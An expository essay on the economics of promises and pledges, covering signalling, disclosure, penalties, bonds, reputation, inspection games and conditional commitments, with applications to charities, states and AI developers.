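Charities often collect pledges that donors later fail to honour. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) argue that such pledges can still be useful because they help a charity learn about its donors' motives. In their experiment, donors sorted themselves by choosing whether to pledge. Thanking those who pledged then significantly reduced the number who backed out. Screening donors therefore also helped to constrain them, because it showed the charity whom to thank.

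This kind of sorting need not favour reliable donors. In other experiments with real donations, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia linked some people's changes of mind about giving to a wish for flexibility. Such people may find a revocable pledge attractive because they can back out of it.

Listeners may learn more from what a promiser did last time. In *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2023) first had people play a version of the trust game online, with a ready-made promise. They then put each B who had promised into a group with two new partners and a shared pool of 60 tokens. Each member could withdraw up to 20 tokens per round and earned 10 cents per token withdrawn. Every token left in the pool paid each member 5 cents, so members earned the most individually by withdrawing all 20, even though the group earned the most if nobody withdrew any. Before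 each of the five rounds, all three pledged how much they would withdraw.

B's who had kept their promise in the trust game withdrew about three fewer tokens per round than those who had broken it. Reliability therefore seems to be partly a lasting trait, and selection can work only if it is. Both groups took more than they had pledged. The gap between them was small at first, but in the last two rounds the promise-breakers exceeded their pledges by about four tokens and the promise-keepers by about two.

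Goeschl and Soldà told some of the new partners about B's earlier behaviour. Partners who knew that B had kept a promise withdrew an average of 11.8 tokens per round, compared with 14.2 among partners whose B had also kept a promise but who did not know it. Learning that B had broken a promise made no significant difference. People may already have expected strangers to break their promises, although the experiment did not test this. Goeschl and Soldà suggest that publicising countries' good records could help cooperation under the Paris climate agreement.

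### How much conscience is useful

*Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2020) presents a model in which people are better off the more it hurts them to break a promise, but only up to a point.

Two partners work on a joint project. Each first promises a level of effort between 0 and 1, then chooses how much effort to actually make. Each receives the product of the two efforts, minus a cost of *c*/2 times the square of their own effort. Suppose *c* is 1.1. If both work fully, each earns 0.45. But each partner does best by working slightly less than the other, at the other's effort divided by 1.1. Each therefore keeps reducing their effort in response to the other until neither does any work.

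Heller and Sturrock then add a psychological cost of reneging, equal to λ/2 times the square of the gap between promised and actual effort. A larger λ means a stronger conscience. Putting some values of λ into their equations, with *c* still at 1.1 and both partners alike, gives:

| Strength of conscience (λ) | Promised effort | Actual effort | Earnings of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
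| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.01, promises are too weak to stop the partners from undercutting each other, so neither gains by making a large one. At 1 or 7, a large promise is believable and encourages the other partner, who is still flexible enough to work harder in response. At 10, both partners will do almost exactly what they promised, whatever the other does. A larger promise then draws little extra effort from the other partner, so each tries to promise slightly less than the other, and they undercut each other in their promises instead of their work.

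Heller and Sturrock also ask which consciences would spread if people copied whoever earned the most. When effort is easy enough, with *c* below about 1.25, a population settles at the strongest conscience that still supports full promises, about 7.8 in this example. This result would help explain why people in experiments sometimes keep their word and sometimes break it. But it depends on partners seeing each other's λ before they promise, and adverse selection could return if consciences were hidden.

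### When to expect advantageous selection

Whether reliable or unreliable people are more likely to promise depends on how much the reliable lose by keeping a promise and how much the unreliable lose by breaking one. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to everyone. People who would keep a promise will make it if they lose less than 5 by keeping it, and people who would break it will make it if they lose less than 5 by breaking it, through guilt or anything else. If reliable people would lose 2 and unreliable people would lose 6, only the reliable ones promise. If the two figures are swapped, only the unreliable ones do.

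Advantageous selection is therefore most likely when keeping the promise is easy for people who intend to keep it and breaking it would make the others feel guilty. The trust game is favourable in both respects. Nearly half of the B's in the original experiment rolled without having made any promise, so promising to roll added little or no burden for them. A B who promised falsely also had to deceive a particular person. A promise in the speaker's own words should help too, because it takes some effort and makes a lie feel more personal. Cheats have less reason to refuse a standard form that everyone signs on request.

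The experiments may be a poor guide to larger promises, since B gave up only $4 by rolling. If every payoff in the trust game were a thousand times larger, guilt in Charness and Dufwenberg's formula would grow as much as the temptation to cheat, because it depends on how much A loses, and B would make the same choice as before. If B instead had a fixed dislike of lying, worth $10, it would stop B from cheating for $4 but not for $4,000. The more promise-keeping depends on a fixed dislike of lying, the less we can infer from the laboratory results about promises worth millions.

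Delay seems to matter less, at least over short periods. In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider found that communication, mostly through promises, raised trust and trustworthiness by about 50 percent, even when three weeks passed before the promiser had to act. Many companies and governments make promises that run for years, during which the cost of keeping them can change.

Firms and states also differ from a student in an experiment because the person who makes the promise is often not the one who has to keep it. A chief executive may feel bound by a pledge she announced, but her successor may see it as someone else's mistake, much as Vanberg's deciders felt little obligation to honour a stranger's promise. Responsibility is also easy to divide among many people in an organisation, so nobody feels much guilt when it breaks its word. On the other hand, the threat of losing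 customers or damaging its reputation can keep an organisation honest, and anonymous one-off games remove that threat. A firm's pledge has to rely more on this threat, which can remain after the people who made the pledge have left.

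## Costly signals: which costs separate reliable from unreliable promisers

A company may give something up to convince people that its pledge is sincere, for example by paying a large joining fee or holding an expensive launch. Such a sacrifice shows only that the company expected to gain more than it gave up, though many people take it as proof of good faith. A swindler who plans to steal his clients' savings may also expect to gain enough to justify renting an impressive office.

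### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a sacrifice is informative. An employer can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the more productive workers *y*/2 in money, time and effort, and costs the others *y*.

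Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain standard and 1 to everyone else. If the standard is 1.5, productive workers study because reaching it costs them 0.75, less than the extra pay of 1, while the others don't because it would cost them 1.5. The employer is then right to believe that educated workers are more productive, even though their education taught them nothing useful. Any standard between 1 and 2 has this effect, since everyone would study if it were below 1 and nobody would if it were above 2.

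Under Spence's condition, a signal separates reliable from unreliable promisers if it costs reliable ones less than they gain from being believed, and costs unreliable ones more than they gain. The size of a sacrifice alone doesn't determine whether it meets this condition.

Even a signal that separates people perfectly can be wasteful. If half of the workers are in the more productive group and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With an education standard of 1.5, the more productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25, and the others earn 1. Both groups are worse off than if nobody studied, and the employer still pays an average wage of 1.5. Separation is more useful with promises, because a listener who can recognise the unreliable parties can avoid relying on them.

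### A signing fee that drives out reliable parties

The earlier model of who promises shows how a sacrifice can backfire. When the costs of keeping the promise ranged evenly from 0 to 20, all 20 unreliable parties promised, but only 20 of the 80 reliable ones did. The keep rate *r* was therefore 50 percent, and the value of trust, 10*r*, was 5.

Now suppose the organisers charge everyone 0.5 to sign. A reliable party pays the fee and bears the cost of keeping the promise, while an unreliable party pays only the fee. Reliable parties with costs between 4.5 and 5 therefore leave first. Their departure lowers the keep rate and makes trust less valuable, so more reliable parties leave, while all the unreliable ones stay.

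With a fee of *f*, the number of reliable promisers is 4(10*r* − *f*). Putting this into the formula for the keep rate and rearranging gives:

10*r*² − (5 + *f*)*r* + *f* = 0

When the fee *f* is 0.5, the keep rate settles at about 44 percent, with 15 reliable promisers and 20 unreliable ones. The equation has a second solution at about 11 percent, but it is unstable, since any further loss of trust would lead everyone to stop signing. When *f* is more than about 0.86, the equation has no solution, and no level of trust can last. If the organisers charge 2, for example, the keep rate falls from 50 percent to 38, then 26, then 11. Trust is then worth only 1.1, so even the unreliable promisers no longer think the fee is worth paying.

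A signal can help if it costs the unreliable parties more:

| Cost of signal to reliable parties | Cost of signal to unreliable parties | Keep rate | Reliable promisers | Unreliable promisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | No trust | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 20 | 13 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.00 | 36 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the signal costs unreliable parties more than even complete trust is worth, so none of them sends it. Trust rises to 10, and 16 additional reliable parties promise even though the signal costs them 1. In the row above, the signal costs too little to keep out every unreliable party. Some join until trust is worth exactly 6, and the rest then have no reason to join.

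An equal fee can still work if reliable parties have more to gain from being believed. A restaurant that serves good food can spend heavily on its dining room because its customers will come back for years. A bad restaurant gets most of its customers only once and may never recover the money. In the model, suppose listeners catch unreliable parties so quickly that complete trust is worth only 4 to an unreliable party. A fee of 5 would then keep all the unreliable parties out. The 20 reliable parties with costs below 5 would still sign, and all of them would keep their word.

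### Gifts that revealed nothing

People in many societies have given small gifts to show that they can be trusted. In *Pledging one’s trustworthiness through gifts*, Danese and Mittone (2022) cite the old Germanic custom of handing over a glove or a coin when making a contract. They tested a modern equivalent with 120 students at the University of Trento.

The students played 20 rounds of a trust game. In each round, a sender had 10 points and could pass any number of them to a partner. The experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed, and the partner decided how much to return. In some versions, the partner could first give the sender a token, such as an eraser, a rubber band or a Monopoly banknote. The students kept the real objects at the end.

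Partners gave a token at least 70 percent of the time when they had one. When the computer matched players with a new partner every round, senders passed about 1.2 more points after receiving a token. But partners who gave a token did not return significantly more than those who didn't, and the estimate for them was slightly lower. In about a third of cases with new partners, the token seemed to be bait. On average, senders in these pairs got back less than they passed, and they passed less as the game went on.

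Spence's condition would predict this, because an eraser costs a cheat no more than it costs an honest player. Danese and Mittone suspected that the tokens had seemed cheap because they were free, so they gave 24 new students €10 each and let them buy tokens with it. The students spent an average of €3.60, but about a third of the gifts to new partners still seemed to be bait. Charging for tokens made them more expensive for everyone, but no more so for cheats than for honest players. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about gifts that an unreliable person would find harder to give. Tokens in a laboratory also lack the ritual meaning that may have made breaking faith shameful in traditional societies.

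Playing with the same partner throughout had a much larger effect. Senders in those pairs passed an average of 5 to 6 points, compared with 1 to 3 in other pairs. They could judge their partner by earlier rounds, and a token made no significant difference to how much they passed.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A government can back its promise to defend an ally by spending money on troops, or its president can announce the promise on television and risk humiliation if he breaks it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls the first method sinking costs and the second tying hands. A leader who sinks costs incurs them at the outset, whatever happens later, while one who ties his hands incurs them only if he fails to follow through. In the second case they are usually "audience costs", the political damage that voters or other people at home inflict on him for backing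 down.

The signing fee in the model is a sunk cost, so it burdens reliable parties as well as unreliable ones. Tying hands does not burden a party that is certain to keep its word. Sinking costs can still separate reliable governments from unreliable ones if those that care most about an ally also gain most from deterring an attack on it, just as the good restaurant gains most from attracting customers.

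In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands. But being able to tie their hands also makes war more likely, partly because a leader who has made backing down damaging to himself may have to fight if challenged.

Fearon acknowledges that leaders sometimes bluff, which his model does not explain. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers one possible reason. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes backing down less attractive. In his model, bluffing becomes possible when one action both sinks costs and ties hands in this way. Audience costs may also matter less than the theory suggests. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, cites a study by Marc Trachtenberg that found little evidence that they were crucial in any of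 a dozen great-power crises.

Quek argues that there are two methods beyond Fearon's two. The first is to take on installment costs, such as the years of maintenance a government commits itself to when it builds a foreign base. The second is to take on reducible costs, which a government incurs now but can recover or offset by following through, much like a refundable deposit. Quek's everyday example is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed their bags. The effort of packing is wasted only if they are bluffing.

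Quek tested the four methods by asking 1,707 American adults how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat of war. Each person read about one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when it was low. The experiment measured which signals people found convincing in a short description, not which signals separate sincere governments from bluffers.

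The signals people find convincing are not always the informative ones. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players were more likely to sink costs if the experimenters had given them a stronger reason to fight, so the signal was informative. But their opponents were no more likely to give way after seeing it. In Trento, by contrast, people responded to a signal that carried no information.

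The distinction also applies to membership of international bodies. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative ways such bodies might influence states. A state might behave well after joining because membership makes cheating costly, or it might have joined, at some expense, to show that it already intended to behave well. The first explanation corresponds to the constraining effect in the experiments on promises, and the second to the screening effect.

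### When everyone feels obliged to sign

Courts in the United States generally enforce a promise only if the promiser gets something of value in return, which lawyers call consideration. Some courts accept a token payment, so two people who want a binding promise can exchange a dollar for it. Presumably, anyone who goes to this trouble wants the law to enforce the promise.

Gamage and Kedem (2006), in *Commodification and Contract Formation*, dispute this. Once some people make their promises legally binding, listeners may become suspicious of those who don't. Reliable people may then bind themselves only to avoid looking unreliable, while wishing the option did not exist.

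An example shows how this could happen. Suppose 90 out of 100 promisers are reliable and complete trust is worth 10. When nobody can make a binding promise, everyone makes the same informal one and receives trust worth 9. A new law then lets promisers bind themselves, which costs a reliable promiser 2 in legal fees and worry but would cost an unreliable one more than 10 in damages. A reliable promiser that binds itself is left with 8, so at first it has no reason to. But suppose 60 reliable promisers do so anyway, perhaps on their lawyers' advice. Only 30 of the remaining 40 promisers are now reliable, so an informal promise is worth 7.5. The other 30 reliable promisers then bind themselves, and all 90 reliable promisers end up with 8 instead of 9.

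Listeners gain because they can now recognise the 10 unreliable parties. But Gamage and Kedem argue that recipients of promises can also lose, since promisers who have to pay for legal security may promise less. A long list of signatories to a binding code is therefore poor evidence that they wanted the code, even when signing is good evidence that they will comply.

Gamage and Kedem also think that social norms limit the problem. Someone who promises to take a partner out for a birthday would cause offence by asking for a dollar to make the promise enforceable. In their view, such taboos block the legal formality mainly where a promise matters for the message it sends, which is also where people would be most likely to bind themselves just for show. They admit that their understanding of how these norms work in practice is tentative. But if they are right, listeners should not infer anything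 from the absence of a formality that would have been insulting.

### Proof and silence

A reliable party would not need to make a sacrifice if it could prove its reliability. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, when people can prove what they know, others can also learn from their silence.

Suppose five companies have a 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent chance of reporting a serious accident, and each can prove its figure by opening its records. If all five stay silent, a listener assumes the average, 50 percent, for each. The two companies above that average gain by opening their records. The average for the three silent companies is then 30 percent, so the company with a 50 percent chance opens its records too. That leaves an average of 20 percent, and the company with a 30 percent chance does the same. Only the worst company has nothing to gain by opening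 its records, and the listener can infer its figure from its silence.

Economists call this unravelling. It resembles the collapse of Akerlof's used-car market, except that here the best companies leave the silent group, which reveals how reliable every company is. The argument assumes that companies can withhold evidence but not forge it, that listeners know every company has records to show, and that listeners draw the right conclusion from silence.

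DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, review several ways in which unravelling can fail. Listeners may not know whether a silent party is able to prove anything. If the example had two companies at each level and only one of each pair had kept records, the five without records would have to stay silent. The companies with records and a 30 or 10 percent chance of reporting could stay silent too. The silent group's average credibility would be about 41 percent, so neither of those two companies would have a reason to speak.

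Disclosure may also be expensive. If opening the records cost each of the original five companies the equivalent of 25 percentage points of credibility, only the two best would do it. The company with a 50 percent chance would be left with 25 after paying, so it would stay silent and accept 30.

Unravelling can fail even when proof is free, because the proof may also reveal information that the other side can exploit. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, one country offers to divide a disputed territory with a rival but does not know how strong the rival's army is. The rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. A strong rival may therefore refuse inspection. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, it offers too little for a strong rival to accept, and they fight a war that inspection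 could have prevented.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. The second country would reveal its secrets only if the first had already committed to a settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. They prove that, under idealised conditions, such arrangements can achieve any feasible outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it could make itself while the others tried to punish it. This includes outcomes that avoid war. But the parties in the model are computer programs that can read one another's commitments perfectly, which they say current systems cannot do. The practical lesson for human institutions is that refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of bad faith when the inspector could misuse what it finds.

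Disclosure works better for facts than for intentions. A company can prove that it has reported past accidents or hired inspectors, but not that it will resist temptation next year. Similarly, an AI developer that gives outsiders access to its models gives them evidence of facts, not of its intentions.

### Explicit promises and ordinary conduct

Listeners can also judge a party by its actions apart from its promises. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, recommends this for companies that develop AI. She counts as a signal any visible action or omission that others can learn from. A company's published ethical principles may honestly express their writers' intentions and still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because it also responds to competitors and investors.

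Rosenstock argues that asking for credible commitments makes everyone want the benefits of making a promise without the burden of keeping it. She would rather look for broader evidence of trustworthiness. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, she suggests asking whether a company is competent, knows that people are relying on it, and treats their reliance as a reason to act. Useful evidence might include its past performance or its willingness to accept audits.

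Her argument fits well with Spence's condition. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which shows that they would be hard to catch. A healthy gazelle needs that agility anyway, while a sick one may be unable to jump. Similarly, a developer that intends to test its models needs experienced testers whether or not it has made a pledge, so hiring them adds little to its costs. For a developer that plans to skip the tests, hiring them is mostly a waste of money.

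Some reliable parties may also make no pledge because others can judge their conduct directly. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. In the model, some able workers skip the costly signal, and the better-informed employers hire them. Similarly, a developer whose main customers can examine its work might see little point in signing a public pledge, so an outsider could be wrong to take the lack of one as a bad sign.

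But companies can also behave well just for show. Rosenstock warns that any signal tends to lose its meaning once people reward it. Teachers used to treat a good essay as evidence that a student had learned the material, until ChatGPT let students produce one without learning anything. A developer may likewise publish true but flattering test scores and leave out the poor ones, and outsiders usually know too little to notice. She recommends using a variety of measures, which are harder to manipulate than a single one.

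Past conduct is also weak evidence of how a company will respond to temptations it has never faced. A developer may test every model carefully while it has no serious rivals, then rush the tests when a competitor is about to overtake it. Unlike vague principles or a record of good behaviour, an explicit pledge at least states in advance what the company should do then, so others can tell whether it has backed out. Conduct is most informative when the company has already given something up to keep to the same standard, such as an earlier launch or a contract.

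## Penalties, deposits, reputation and the chance of being caught

Once a pledge clearly specifies what a company must do, other people can penalize the company for breaking it. They may then believe the pledge without knowing anything about the company's character, because even a dishonest company has no reason to break its word if it would lose more than it gained.

### Adding a penalty to the model

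The model of who promises had no penalty for breaking a promise. When the reliable parties' costs ranged from 0 to 20, half of the promisers were unreliable and trust was worth 5.

Now suppose breaking the promise costs a party *k* on average, through a fine, a lost deposit or lost customers. An unreliable party promises only if being trusted is worth more than *k* to it. Reliable parties keep their word, so we assume for now that they never pay.

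| Expected cost of breaking the promise (*k*) | Keep rate | Reliable promisers | Unreliable promisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 24 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | 40 | 0 |

A penalty of up to 5 changes nothing, because the trust that cheats receive is still worth at least as much. An organiser who tried a penalty of 3 and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work. Between 5 and 10, cheats leave and reliable parties join until trust is worth exactly *k*. At 10 or more, even complete trust is not worth the penalty, so only reliable parties promise.

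The unreliable parties in the model break their promises whatever happens, so a penalty can only stop them from making promises. Many real cheats are opportunists who would keep a promise if that cost them less than breaking it. Suppose the 20 unreliable parties were opportunists whose costs of keeping a promise also ranged evenly from 0 to 20. When *k* is 10, the ten with costs below 10 would make the promise and keep it, raising the number of kept promises from 40 to 50. The penalty would then constrain some opportunists as well as screen out others.

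### Detection and false accusations

A cheat is penalized only if caught, so *k* is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. For *k* to equal 10, the penalty has to be 50 if the chance of detection is 20 percent, and 200 if it is 5 percent. Many parties don't have that much to lose, like the builder with only $5 million left who could bid recklessly for a bridge. A party that owns 25 cannot lose 50, so the only way to deter it is to raise the chance of detection to at least 40 percent.

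Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of finding a party guilty even though it kept its promise. With a penalty of 50, this costs the party 2.5 on average. A reliable party then signs only if keeping the promise would cost it less than 7.5, so the share of reliable parties that sign falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, or from 40 parties to 30, while cheats still don't sign.

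A harsher penalty makes this worse. At a penalty of 100, false accusations cost reliable parties 5 on average, and only 20 of them sign. At 200, none do. Better detection helps if it doesn't lead to more false accusations. If inspectors caught 40 percent of cheats and still accused only 5 percent of innocent parties, a penalty of 25 would be enough and 35 reliable parties would sign. But if inspectors caught more cheats only by becoming more suspicious, and so accused 10 percent of innocent parties, there would be no gain. The penalty could fall to 25, but innocent parties would still lose 2.5 on average.

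If the penalty deters every cheat from signing, every accusation is false. The organisers may notice this and start forgiving the accused, but if cheats expect forgiveness, they will start signing again.

### Deposits and hostages

A bond is something of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise and otherwise gets back. Unlike the signing fee that drove out reliable parties, a bond mainly burdens parties that cheat. It also avoids having to collect a fine from someone who has already spent the money. Reliable parties still lose interest on the bond, so a deposit of 50 held for a year at 4 percent costs them 2 even if the holder returns it all.

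In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) explains that if the other side is sure to notice a breach, the bond must be worth more to the promiser than the gain from cheating. The seller in the earlier example, who stood to gain an extra $80 by cheating, would have to put up more than $80.

A cash deposit gives whoever holds it a reason to cheat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a buyer who orders rice for delivery in a month. The seller worries that the buyer will find cheaper rice and refuse delivery, so it asks for a deposit. The seller then has a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. Friedman's solution has the buyer leave his eldest son with the seller instead. The son is precious to the buyer, but the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

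Economists use the word "hostage" for any bond of this kind. Parisi (2017) contrasts hostages with collateral, which both sides usually value about equally. He cites Oliver Williamson's story of the "ugly princess", in which a king under siege has to hand over one of his two daughters and chooses the uglier one because his enemies will be less tempted to keep her. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, sees such arrangements as a way to support trade and alliances. He argues that they appear mainly where the parties make specialised investments they cannot reverse, as when a supplier builds a factory that suits only one customer.

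The holder of a hostage may not know how much the hostage is worth to the other side. Friedman describes the case of John Marshal, a baron who held Newbury Castle during a twelfth-century English civil war. John promised King Stephen that he would surrender if no army relieved him within three days, and he gave his young son William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill him, and William survived to become regent of England.

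Stephen overestimated how much John cared about his son, but he also made a threat he had no wish to carry out. This can happen when a hostage is worthless to its holder. Someone who gains nothing from the forfeit may relent, while a creditor who can keep a cash deposit will gladly do so. A neutral third party that both sides trust can avoid both problems by holding the money.

A hostage that is worthless to its holder also doesn't compensate the holder for a broken promise. Raub's main example is an employer who pays to train a new employee and worries that the employee will leave for a better job. The employee might sign a contract to repay the training costs if he leaves early, which would compensate the employer. Or he might buy a house near the office, which wouldn't compensate the employer but would make leaving more expensive. Buying the house can also be a signal that meets Spence's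 condition, because it is a smaller sacrifice for someone who doesn't expect offers from elsewhere.

Raub also considers promisers who lose the hostage through bad luck, such as an employee who falls ill and cannot continue. A larger hostage then makes cheating less attractive, but beyond some point even reliable people refuse to risk it. In his model, this limit exists only if blameless people can lose the hostage, just as harsh penalties in the model above put off reliable parties only because inspectors make mistakes. This may help explain why employment contracts usually ask for only part of the training costs. In the experiments Raub reviews, people were much more willing to trust when they would be compensated if the other side let them down.

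### Courts

A court can impose a penalty without relying on the victim's willingness to punish. But to make a cheat pay, the victim has to discover the breach, afford a lawsuit, prove the case and collect the money. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, the cheat pays only about 24 percent of the time. Courts usually order the cheat to compensate the victim for the loss, not to pay several times that amount. If the compensation is about equal to what the cheat gained, cheating is still profitable on average.

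Courts are most useful where a breach is easy to prove, as with an unpaid debt. They are less useful for a promise to do "as much as possible", because a judge cannot easily decide what would have been enough. Most public pledges create no legal duty, so the victim of a broken pledge usually cannot sue for breach.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

Even without a court or a deposit, a promiser may keep its word to protect future business. Raub distinguishes two ways repeated dealings help. People can learn from a partner's past behaviour, and they can later reward or punish a partner for what it does now. The South African lender in Karlan and Zinman's experiment used such a reward, offering cheaper future loans to borrowers who repaid.

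The threat of losing business is enough to make a promiser keep its word only if it values the future enough. Suppose the seller in the earlier example receives the same $100 order every month and earns $20 each time it delivers. If it ever keeps the money and sends nothing, it gains $100 once and the buyer never orders again.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar the seller expects next month. It is below 1 if the seller is impatient or if the orders might stop for some other reason. Honest dealing is worth:

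20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20/(1 − δ)

Honesty is worth at least $100 to the seller if δ is 0.8 or more. If δ is 0.9, it is worth $200, so the seller delivers. If δ is 0.7, perhaps because the buyer may soon retire, it is worth only $67, so the seller does better by cheating.

The harder cheating is to detect, the higher δ must be to keep the seller honest. Suppose the seller can gain an extra $80 by sending a worthless imitation, which the buyer recognises only one time in five. The seller loses the future orders only if the buyer recognises the imitation, so the seller stays honest only if δ is at least about 0.95.

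Publicity can help, because a seller that cheats one customer may lose others too. If it has three such customers who talk to one another, and it can cheat only one at a time, a δ of about 0.57 is enough to keep it honest. But if it can cheat all three in the same month, δ must be 0.8 again.

Reputation is least useful when one breach is worth more than all the business that would follow. Raub calls this a "golden opportunity". If the seller, with a δ of 0.9, received an order 50 times the usual size, it would gain an extra $4,000 by cheating, while its future orders would be worth only $180.

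In an extreme case, the breach may be so successful that the promiser no longer needs anyone's trust. A company that drives its rivals out of business, or a country that secretly gains an overwhelming military advantage, may have nothing to fear from a bad reputation. Even a discount factor of 1, which means the promiser values the future as much as the present, does not deter the breach then, because the others can no longer punish the promiser. The others have to discover the breach and respond before it succeeds.

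*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Each could secretly resume work and gain a lead that the other could not undo. The agreement is workable if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either country gains from the pause. As computing power grows, a secret project would take less time to succeed, so deterring it requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains workable for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures rest on assumptions about an imagined scenario, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact number of months.

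### Inspectors and cheats who keep each other guessing

The penalty model treated the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors decide how often to inspect based on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject from studies of arms control in the 1960s to later work on auditing and environmental monitoring.

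Suppose a company gains 10 by cheating and pays a fine of 50 if an inspector visits. A visit costs the inspector 2 but prevents the harm from any cheating, which would otherwise cost the inspector 20.

| | Company complies | Company cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −2, company 0 | Inspector −2, company −40 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, company 0 | Inspector −20, company +10 |

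The inspector and the company each have to be unpredictable, because no predictable pair of choices can last. If the inspector always visited, the company would comply, and the visits would be a waste of money. If the inspector then stopped visiting, the company would cheat, and the inspector would want to visit again.

The company does equally well by cheating or complying if the inspector visits 20 percent of the time, since a fine of 50 then costs it an average of 10. The inspector does equally well by visiting or staying away if the company cheats 10 percent of the time, since staying away then costs an average of 2. These are the only frequencies at which neither side gains by changing. Nobody has to choose at random, and the result is the same if there are many companies, a tenth of them cheat, and the inspector doesn't know which.

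A larger fine does not reduce cheating in this game. If the fine doubles to 100, the inspector needs to visit only 10 percent of the time, but the company still cheats 10 percent of the time, because the cheating rate depends only on the inspector's costs. If a visit costs 1 instead of 2, cheating falls to 5 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that researchers call this effect of fines the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it cites, higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts. A larger fine may therefore reduce cheating, though by less than it would if inspectors kept up their visits.

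The inspector can do much better by committing in advance to how often it will visit. If it announces that it will visit at random 21 percent of the time, and the company believes it, the company complies. The inspector then spends an average of 0.42, whereas it would lose 2 without the announcement. But the announcement is a promise that the inspector may later prefer not to keep, because once every company complies, each visit looks like a waste of money. A law that fixes the number of visits, or a public lottery that chooses the companies, can make the visits harder to skip.

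Inspectors often have too few visits to cover every period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows how to ration them when the other side can count the visits. Suppose an inspector has one visit and two months to cover. A cheat has time for only one violation, which gains it 1 if it succeeds and loses it 1 if the inspector catches it. The cheat can safely act in the second month if the inspector has already used the visit, but will be deterred if the inspector has saved it. The inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of only one third. The cheat then gains an average of one third whether it acts at once or waits to see if the inspector visits in the first month.

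Von Stengel also proves that, in games of this kind, the inspector's best odds of visiting in a given period depend only on how many visits and periods remain. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know how many times the other side has already cheated successfully, which an inspector usually can't find out. If the inspector can commit to these odds in advance, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain.

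### Promises that depend on what others do

Many parties would accept a restriction only if their rivals did too. They can promise to accept it on that condition, which removes the risk of being the only one restricted.

Suppose two companies can each test a product carefully or rush it out. If both test, each gains 6. If both rush, each gains 3. If only one tests, it gains nothing and the other gains 8. A company that promised to test whatever happened would probably end up with nothing. But it could bind itself to test only if the other company makes the same binding promise, and otherwise to rush. If the other company refuses, both rush and the first gains 3, the same as without the promise. If the other company agrees, both test and each gains 6 instead of 3.

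That result assumes the promises are binding. Without a penalty, each company could sign, then secretly rush and get 8 instead of 6. The expected penalty for breaking the promise must therefore exceed 2, so the companies still need a bond, a court or a reputation worth protecting, and some way to find out what the other is doing.

A conditional promise also doesn't guarantee that anyone will go first. If each company expects the other to refuse, neither gains anything by signing. The model of AI companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar weakness. In one possible outcome, the leading company develops its technology up to a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. But it is also stable for every company to race, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology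 can. Racing is a stable outcome in Gan's model of two countries too.

Conditional promises are fragile when mistakes are common. Suppose each of two parties keeps its word but has a 5 percent chance each year of being wrongly accused, and any accusation releases the other from its promise. The agreement then has about a 64 percent chance of collapsing within ten years. The parties can reduce this risk by requiring a second inspection or by responding to a first accusation with a small penalty, but a cheat can exploit this leniency.

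A listener also learns less about a party's type from a conditional promise when the condition is unlikely to be met. A company that dislikes regulation but knows that one of its competitors will never accept a strict rule can safely offer to accept the rule if all of them do. Some AI developers have made conditional promises that depend on what their own systems can do rather than on what rivals do.

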